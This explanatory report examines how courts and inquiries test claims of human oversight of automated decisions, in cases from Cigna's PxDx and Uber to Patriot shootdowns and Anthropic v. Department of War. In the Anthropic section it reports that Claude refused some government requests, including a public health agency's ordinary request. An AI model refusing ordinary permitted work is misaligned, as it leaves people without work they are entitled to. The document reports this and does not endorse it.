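In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, filed on 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could continue. The doctors' role mattered under two laws. Federal benefits law requires whoever runs an employer health plan to follow its terms, and the patients' plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. A California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

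Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. Drozd rejected this reading of the plan, under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His interpretation would matter at trial if the evidence showed that doctors did no more than press a button. He also wrote, assuming the patients' figure was correct, that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight".

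Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims are about how Cigna reviewed their requests.

Drozd dismissed the challenges to PxDx by three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, finding that Cigna had not used the software on their claims. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that there were no such letters for these three. The patients alleged that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of it. Drozd's finding was based on evidence, but it concerned whether Cigna had used the software, not how carefully doctors reviewed its output.

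### Cigna's timetable

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to approve these dates:

- 15 October 2026: the last Cigna representative finishes testifying before trial.
- 29 October 2026: the patients ask to represent everyone in the same position.
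- 11 January 2027: Cigna responds to that request.
- 15 March 2027: the patients reply.
- 17 May 2027: last day for most other motions.

An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted. The patients will have to prove their case at trial.

California tightened its rule in January 2025. It now bars health plans from letting software deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires the licensed professional to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. This makes a claim of human review easier to disprove, because a doctor who never opened the patient's file is very unlikely to have considered that history.

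### Hiring software

Employers who screen applicants with software also say that people make the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that the software company Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday says that its customers keep control of hiring.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that its software took part in hiring decisions. One of his examples was a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 she allowed his age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

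The time of the email makes it plausible that nobody read the application, but doesn't prove it. Even if nobody did, someone at the employer may have chosen the criterion that Mobley failed. Workday's and the employers' records could show who set the criteria and whether anyone looked at the rejected applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

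Human involvement can determine whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a decision. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A separate article entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

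Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to say that a person decided. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines finalised in 2018. A token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which helps people who cannot see how a company reached its decision.

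### Uber and Ola

Drivers' court cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam tested the meaning of "solely". Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It said that its software only flagged unusual activity, that a specialist team in Kraków investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not had a proper chance to speak to them before losing their accounts.

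Uber's procedure may have been weaker than it looked, because two people who rely on the same alert and never hear from the driver can make the same mistake. The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers could judge the alert, which corresponds to the conditions of information and skill. It did not find that they had approved every alert, or measure how many errors they missed. Under this reasoning, a company with a careful team could lose if it documented the team's work badly, which seems fair when only the company has the records.

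The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles to allocate work. A driver may never know that such a score lost them a ride, in which case there is no complaint for an employee to review. These cases were mainly about access to information, and the judgments did not establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

### When a score is the decision

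Many organisations buy a score from another company and let their own staff decide. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a loan to a German woman, who then asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her general information but withheld details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection, because SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, could deny having decided anything, and the bank could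 not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling weakens the defence that a person signed the final letter. But it does not define how much reliance on a score is too much, and as with VioGén, an override rate alone does not show whether staff review the scores properly. To show real review, a bank could produce low-scoring applications it had approved and the facts that persuaded its staff. If it had no such cases, its claim that people decide would look weak, however good the scores were.

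In February 2025 the same court ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. The authority or court can then check the company's explanation even when the customer cannot see all the information.

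### Facial recognition in South Wales

In the policing case, the court accepted that people checked the software's output. South Wales Police scanned crowds with live facial recognition and compared the faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the system had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, challenged the practice. The force said officers never acted on a match unless at least two people, including a police officer, had decided to do so.

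In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), one of Bridges's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The lower court had treated the human check, or "human failsafe", as an answer to the risk that the facial recognition software was less accurate for some groups. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the duty concerns the process by which an authority considers discrimination, and a safeguard against bad outcomes does not fulfil it. The court added that people also make mistakes, especially in identifying faces.

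The force had never tried to find out, directly or through an independent check, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood why a company might do so, but held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. The court did not find that the software was biased.

Bridges also won because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Checking each match could not fix this, because someone had already chosen whose faces to look for. But the court rejected his argument that the force's use of the system was disproportionate.

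The judgment concerns the equality duty, but its reasoning is useful for assessing other claims of human control. An officer comparing two faces can reject a false match but cannot tell from one match whether the software raises more false alarms for one group than another. Finding that out requires results from many people. If the software does raise more false alarms for one group, its members will face more checks and probably more wrongful stops, even if officers catch most of the errors.

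### A case in which the human decision stood

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a judge had remained in control. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge mentioned that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that relying on the score violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept the method secret.

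At a later hearing, the judge said that he had used the score to support his conclusion and would have passed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it and the score had not been decisive. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS on that condition and required reports containing its scores to include warnings about the tool's limits.

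The seriousness of the offence and Loomis's criminal record were on file, so an appeal court could see reasons for the sentence that had nothing to do with COMPAS. Those reasons are better evidence of human control than a signature. The judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weaker evidence, because people cannot easily tell how much a number has influenced them, and nobody recorded his intended sentence before he saw the score. The warnings are also a modest safeguard, since general warnings had little effect in the experiments described earlier.

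### Guidance on meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

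The Act also changes what an organisation gains by proving that a person was involved. The old rule prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with a few exceptions. The new rule generally permits them, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender that cannot prove meaningful human involvement may therefore keep its system but must offer these safeguards.

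Under the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, reviewers must have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. If they routinely agree with a system, they need to be able to show that they have genuinely assessed its output, or their decisions may count as solely automated.

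In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority also issued guidance on meaningful human intervention. It covers the reviewer, the technology and its design, the working process and the organisation's supervision. The authority warns that time pressure can undermine a review. Such guidance helps courts ask better questions, but it sets no minimum review time or detection rate.

### Proof that persuaded courts and proof that did not

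| Proof | Case | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn evidence about which denials produced a PxDx letter | Cigna | Accepted, because the patients offered nothing against it |
| Reasons on file that supported the decision without the score | Loomis | Accepted, together with the judge's own assurance |
| Evidence that low scores nearly always led to refusal | SCHUFA | Could make the score itself the decision |
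| A doctor's sign-off | Cigna | Not enough under the plan if software made the determination |
| An average of 1.2 seconds per denial | Cigna | Helped the case continue, but the court has not tested the figure |
| A description of a specialist review team | Uber | Accepted in 2021, rejected on appeal in 2023 |
| A rule that people check every match | Bridges | Accepted as a fact, but no substitute for checking the software for bias |

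Courts gave more weight to evidence about the particular decision than to general descriptions of a procedure. The three Cigna patients lost because the company could identify what their records would contain if it had used PxDx on their claims, and that information was missing. Uber could describe its procedure but could not show that the people who blocked the drivers were able to judge the evidence. An organisation that expects a challenge should therefore keep the reviewer's reasons, the material they consulted and proof of their qualifications with each file.

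The result also depends on who has to produce the evidence. The Amsterdam appeal court held gaps in Uber's explanation against the company, which had the records. American patients must usually prove their case, and may have to fight for documents for years before they can. A US lawsuit that fails for lack of evidence may show only that the patients could not obtain it.

None of these rulings relied on a measurement of how often human reviewers caught the software's errors. Judges mostly asked who had the power to decide and whether that person had used it, which is what the contracts and Article 22 required. A doctor who reads every file but misses most of the errors could meet that requirement. If an insurer also tells customers that human review protects them from the software's mistakes, evidence that a doctor made the decision is not enough to prove that claim.

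## Military claims before inquiries, legislatures and courts

Relatives of people killed in military strikes can almost never force armed forces to hand over records of how they reached a decision, as civilian plaintiffs sometimes can with companies. The best evidence about human control in combat therefore comes from armed forces investigating themselves. Three of the most useful cases are decades old and involve air-defence systems that predate modern AI.

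### The Vincennes and its recordings

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's accounts with data that Aegis had recorded on tape.

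| | What crew members reported shortly before firing | What the recordings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending, below 8,000 feet | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 450 knots and rising | About 380 knots |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to F-14s | A civilian code |

The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He relied on what his crew told him. The large screens in front of him did not show the aircraft's height, and operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether it was climbing. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, which the airliner had just left.

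Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. He found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly towards a gun battle. He also recommended improving the displays, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

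A person with full authority decided to fire, and the machine's data were correct. The weak points were the time available and the way the information reached the captain. Without the tapes, the crew's reports that the aircraft was descending would have been hard to disprove.

The Navy also controlled what the public learned from its records. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer when the Vincennes fired, confirmed that the ship had been in Iranian waters at the time, contradicting earlier Navy statements.

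### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of a board of inquiry in 2004.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery also sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

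The board found several contributing causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery was also short of communications equipment, which limited its contact with headquarters.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the unit to make its launchers ready, which was enough to launch the missiles because the system was in automatic mode. If so, the officer gave an order that led to the shot without deciding to fire at that target.

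In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control. It also pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriot units engaged nine missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been for friendly aircraft.

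### What carries over to AI

The Vincennes crew misread correct data, while the crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification. In both cases a person decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would have prevented neither shootdown. The operators also faced pressures like those on people who review AI output, including short deadlines, trust in a usually reliable system, and displays that leave out an important fact.

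The causes of a failure may be harder to find when a system uses modern AI. The British board could examine the Patriot's written criteria and judge them too broad, but a statistical model may have no written criteria to inspect. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a former military officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in input can produce very different outputs and that some systems are difficult to audit afterwards.

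A modern targeting process may also involve many more people than a ship's control room. The decision to shoot down Flight 655 took minutes, but the outdated record behind the Minab school strike had passed through several reviews over years, and an investigator would need records from all of those reviews. The Pentagon released Fogarty's report on Flight 655, with parts removed, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. Its inquiry into Minab was still unpublished almost eight months after the strike.

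### Questions in Congress

American legislators have asked several questions about human control of AI in 2026, but little in the public answers could be used to check whether humans are in control. The answers to Senators Rosen and Kelly, described at the start, were about who decides and what the law requires. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

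On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that people making final decisions often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could intervene before harm occurred.

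Her point is right, but the hearing could not establish how often this happens in American operations. The witnesses Military Times named came from research and advocacy, and none was reported to have brought operational records. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all. He proposed collecting operational data and checking afterwards whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets.

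Feldstein also warned against blaming AI for every problem. AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and people decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. A targeting system could therefore follow its commanders' rules closely and still cause great harm, because the rules were flawed rather than because people had lost control of the system.

The commission opened with a case in which human judgment prevented harm. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Someone approving a target from a list may not have the kind of information Ellison got from seeing the man's face, or time to look for it.

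Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed requiring the Pentagon to state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to them. Section 1057 of an earlier defence law requires the reports but does not specifically require this information. Including it would help investigators find the relevant strikes, but would not show the quality of human review unless the reports also covered what reviewers saw and did.

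Such a duty would also depend on records that the Pentagon may struggle to keep. Its Inspector General reported in May that funding had ended for the platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. If the Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 becomes law, its register of failures and near misses could record errors that killed nobody.

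*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) discusses what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. To test a claim of human control, legislators would need to ask for figures from the kind of target log described earlier. Officials could give those figures in a closed session.

### How the Anthropic case began

*Anthropic v. Department of War* is the most prominent American case about military AI, but it concerns a contract dispute and the government's response to it. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

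Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was not trying to second-guess military operations, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to use a lawful weapon. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions.

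On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said the Pentagon's contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon formally made the designation on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

### Two courts, two results

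On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who is also the judge in the Workday hiring case, temporarily blocked the government's actions. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from choosing another supplier. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Summary judgment decides claims without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute.

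Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that the designation went beyond what the law allowed and did not follow required procedures. The Pentagon had not explained which less intrusive measures it considered, and the official who assessed the risk, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract.

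The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

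| Question | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes, and there was no basis to suspect any | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
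| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |

The results can coexist because the laws are worded differently. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority accepted as reasonable Lin's finding of no bad motive, but held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating it under the broader law, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not openly declared safety restrictions.

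Supporters of the government think intent is the wrong test. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Critics answer that the Pentagon can avoid this risk by buying from another supplier. Seventeen former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before doing the required analysis, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

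Lin's permanent injunction remains in place, but so does the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the request appears to be public. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

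### Whether the supplier can change a deployed model

The factual dispute most relevant to control was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. If it could, the military's claim to control its own systems would be weaker. Michael said in a memorandum of 2 March that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during fighting. He repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March, but in his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions.

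Anthropic gave Lin sworn evidence that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only supply a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. The government offered no contrary evidence, and Lin treated the point as undisputed.

The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future model. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyers said AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to the Associated Press report *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). Lin answered that the same risk applied to other AI suppliers and that nothing suggested Anthropic would hide such a change.

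The D.C. Circuit gave the risk more weight. The government had also dropped the claim about changing deployed models there, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, including one involving a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

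The two courts therefore disagreed less about the technology than their results suggest. Neither decision depended on Anthropic controlling a model during an operation. A supplier does shape the model beforehand through training, and that influence can remain after the supplier loses access. Testing each version can limit the risk but cannot rule out behaviour that the tests don't trigger.

The same evidence shows how little a supplier can do to verify human control. Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing was only a contract term, which the company could not enforce technically. It also could not see the military's requests to Claude. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for those requests, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic therefore cannot vouch for how carefully people review strikes that involve its model, and the government holds any records that could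 show this.

### What the case left undecided

Neither court decided whether people control AI-assisted strikes, or whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons. They did not need to, because whether a company is right about its product does not determine whether the government illegally retaliated against it or lawfully rejected it as a supplier.

Madeline Batt, a lawyer at the Tech Justice Law Project, criticised both sides in March for this omission. In *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, Batt (2026) argues that they were debating fully autonomous weapons while American forces in Iran were approving AI-generated targets without meaningful review. She is right that banning full autonomy would not guarantee careful approval. But no court has tested her allegation about the reviews in Iran, and the public record described earlier does not show how long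 reviewers spent on each target.

Michael also claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage rules. Michael later said his claim came from a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them for permission if it wanted an exception to one of those rules. Such a call would have let a company employee delay an operation, which a military could reasonably refuse to accept, but it would not have given the employee the intelligence needed to judge a target.

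### Why strikes rarely reach a judge

No court appears to have ruled on whether people controlled an AI-assisted strike. The families of the passengers on Flight 655 sued over an older system, Aegis, naming the United States and companies involved in making it. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that judges could hear such a case in principle, but dismissed it because the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes combat activities in wartime. The court extended similar protection to the companies, and the same reasoning could protect companies that supply AI for targeting. A trial might have examined whether the ship's displays contributed to the mistake, but the dismissal meant there was none.

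Other cases have failed because judges considered the decision to strike a political matter. In *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), relatives of two men killed by a drone in Yemen argued that the attack was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit declined to review the executive's decision. The government has a serious argument for keeping courts out of such decisions, since judges lack military expertise and a lawsuit during a war could expose plans or make commanders hesitate. The argument is weaker once the operation is over and the question is only what a reviewer saw and did.

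Plaintiffs must also show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, sued after leaked documents indicated that SKYNET, an American programme that analysed phone data, had flagged him as a possible terrorist. In 2018 a judge dismissed his claim because being flagged did not show that the government had put him on a list of people to kill. This case seems to be the closest an American court has come to a dispute about algorithmic targeting, and it ended before anyone examined how people used SKYNET's output.

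The judge let another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue his lawsuit because he said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could harm national security, and the judge dismissed the case in 2019. Two years later an appeals court held that he too lacked standing, because he had not plausibly shown that the United States had targeted him. The evidence that could have linked the strikes to a decision to target him would have been secret.

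Victims often cannot find out whether AI was involved, which would further complicate a lawsuit over its use. When Airwars asked about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, even the American military said it could not tell whether AI had been used. Without a record of AI use, a plaintiff could not show that software had identified the target, and a judge might dismiss the case before considering human review.

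People can avoid some of these obstacles by using the Freedom of Information Act, which lets them request government records without proving that a strike harmed them. But the Pentagon may still withhold properly classified material. The law also generally covers only records that an agency already has, so the Pentagon does not have to reconstruct reviews it never recorded.
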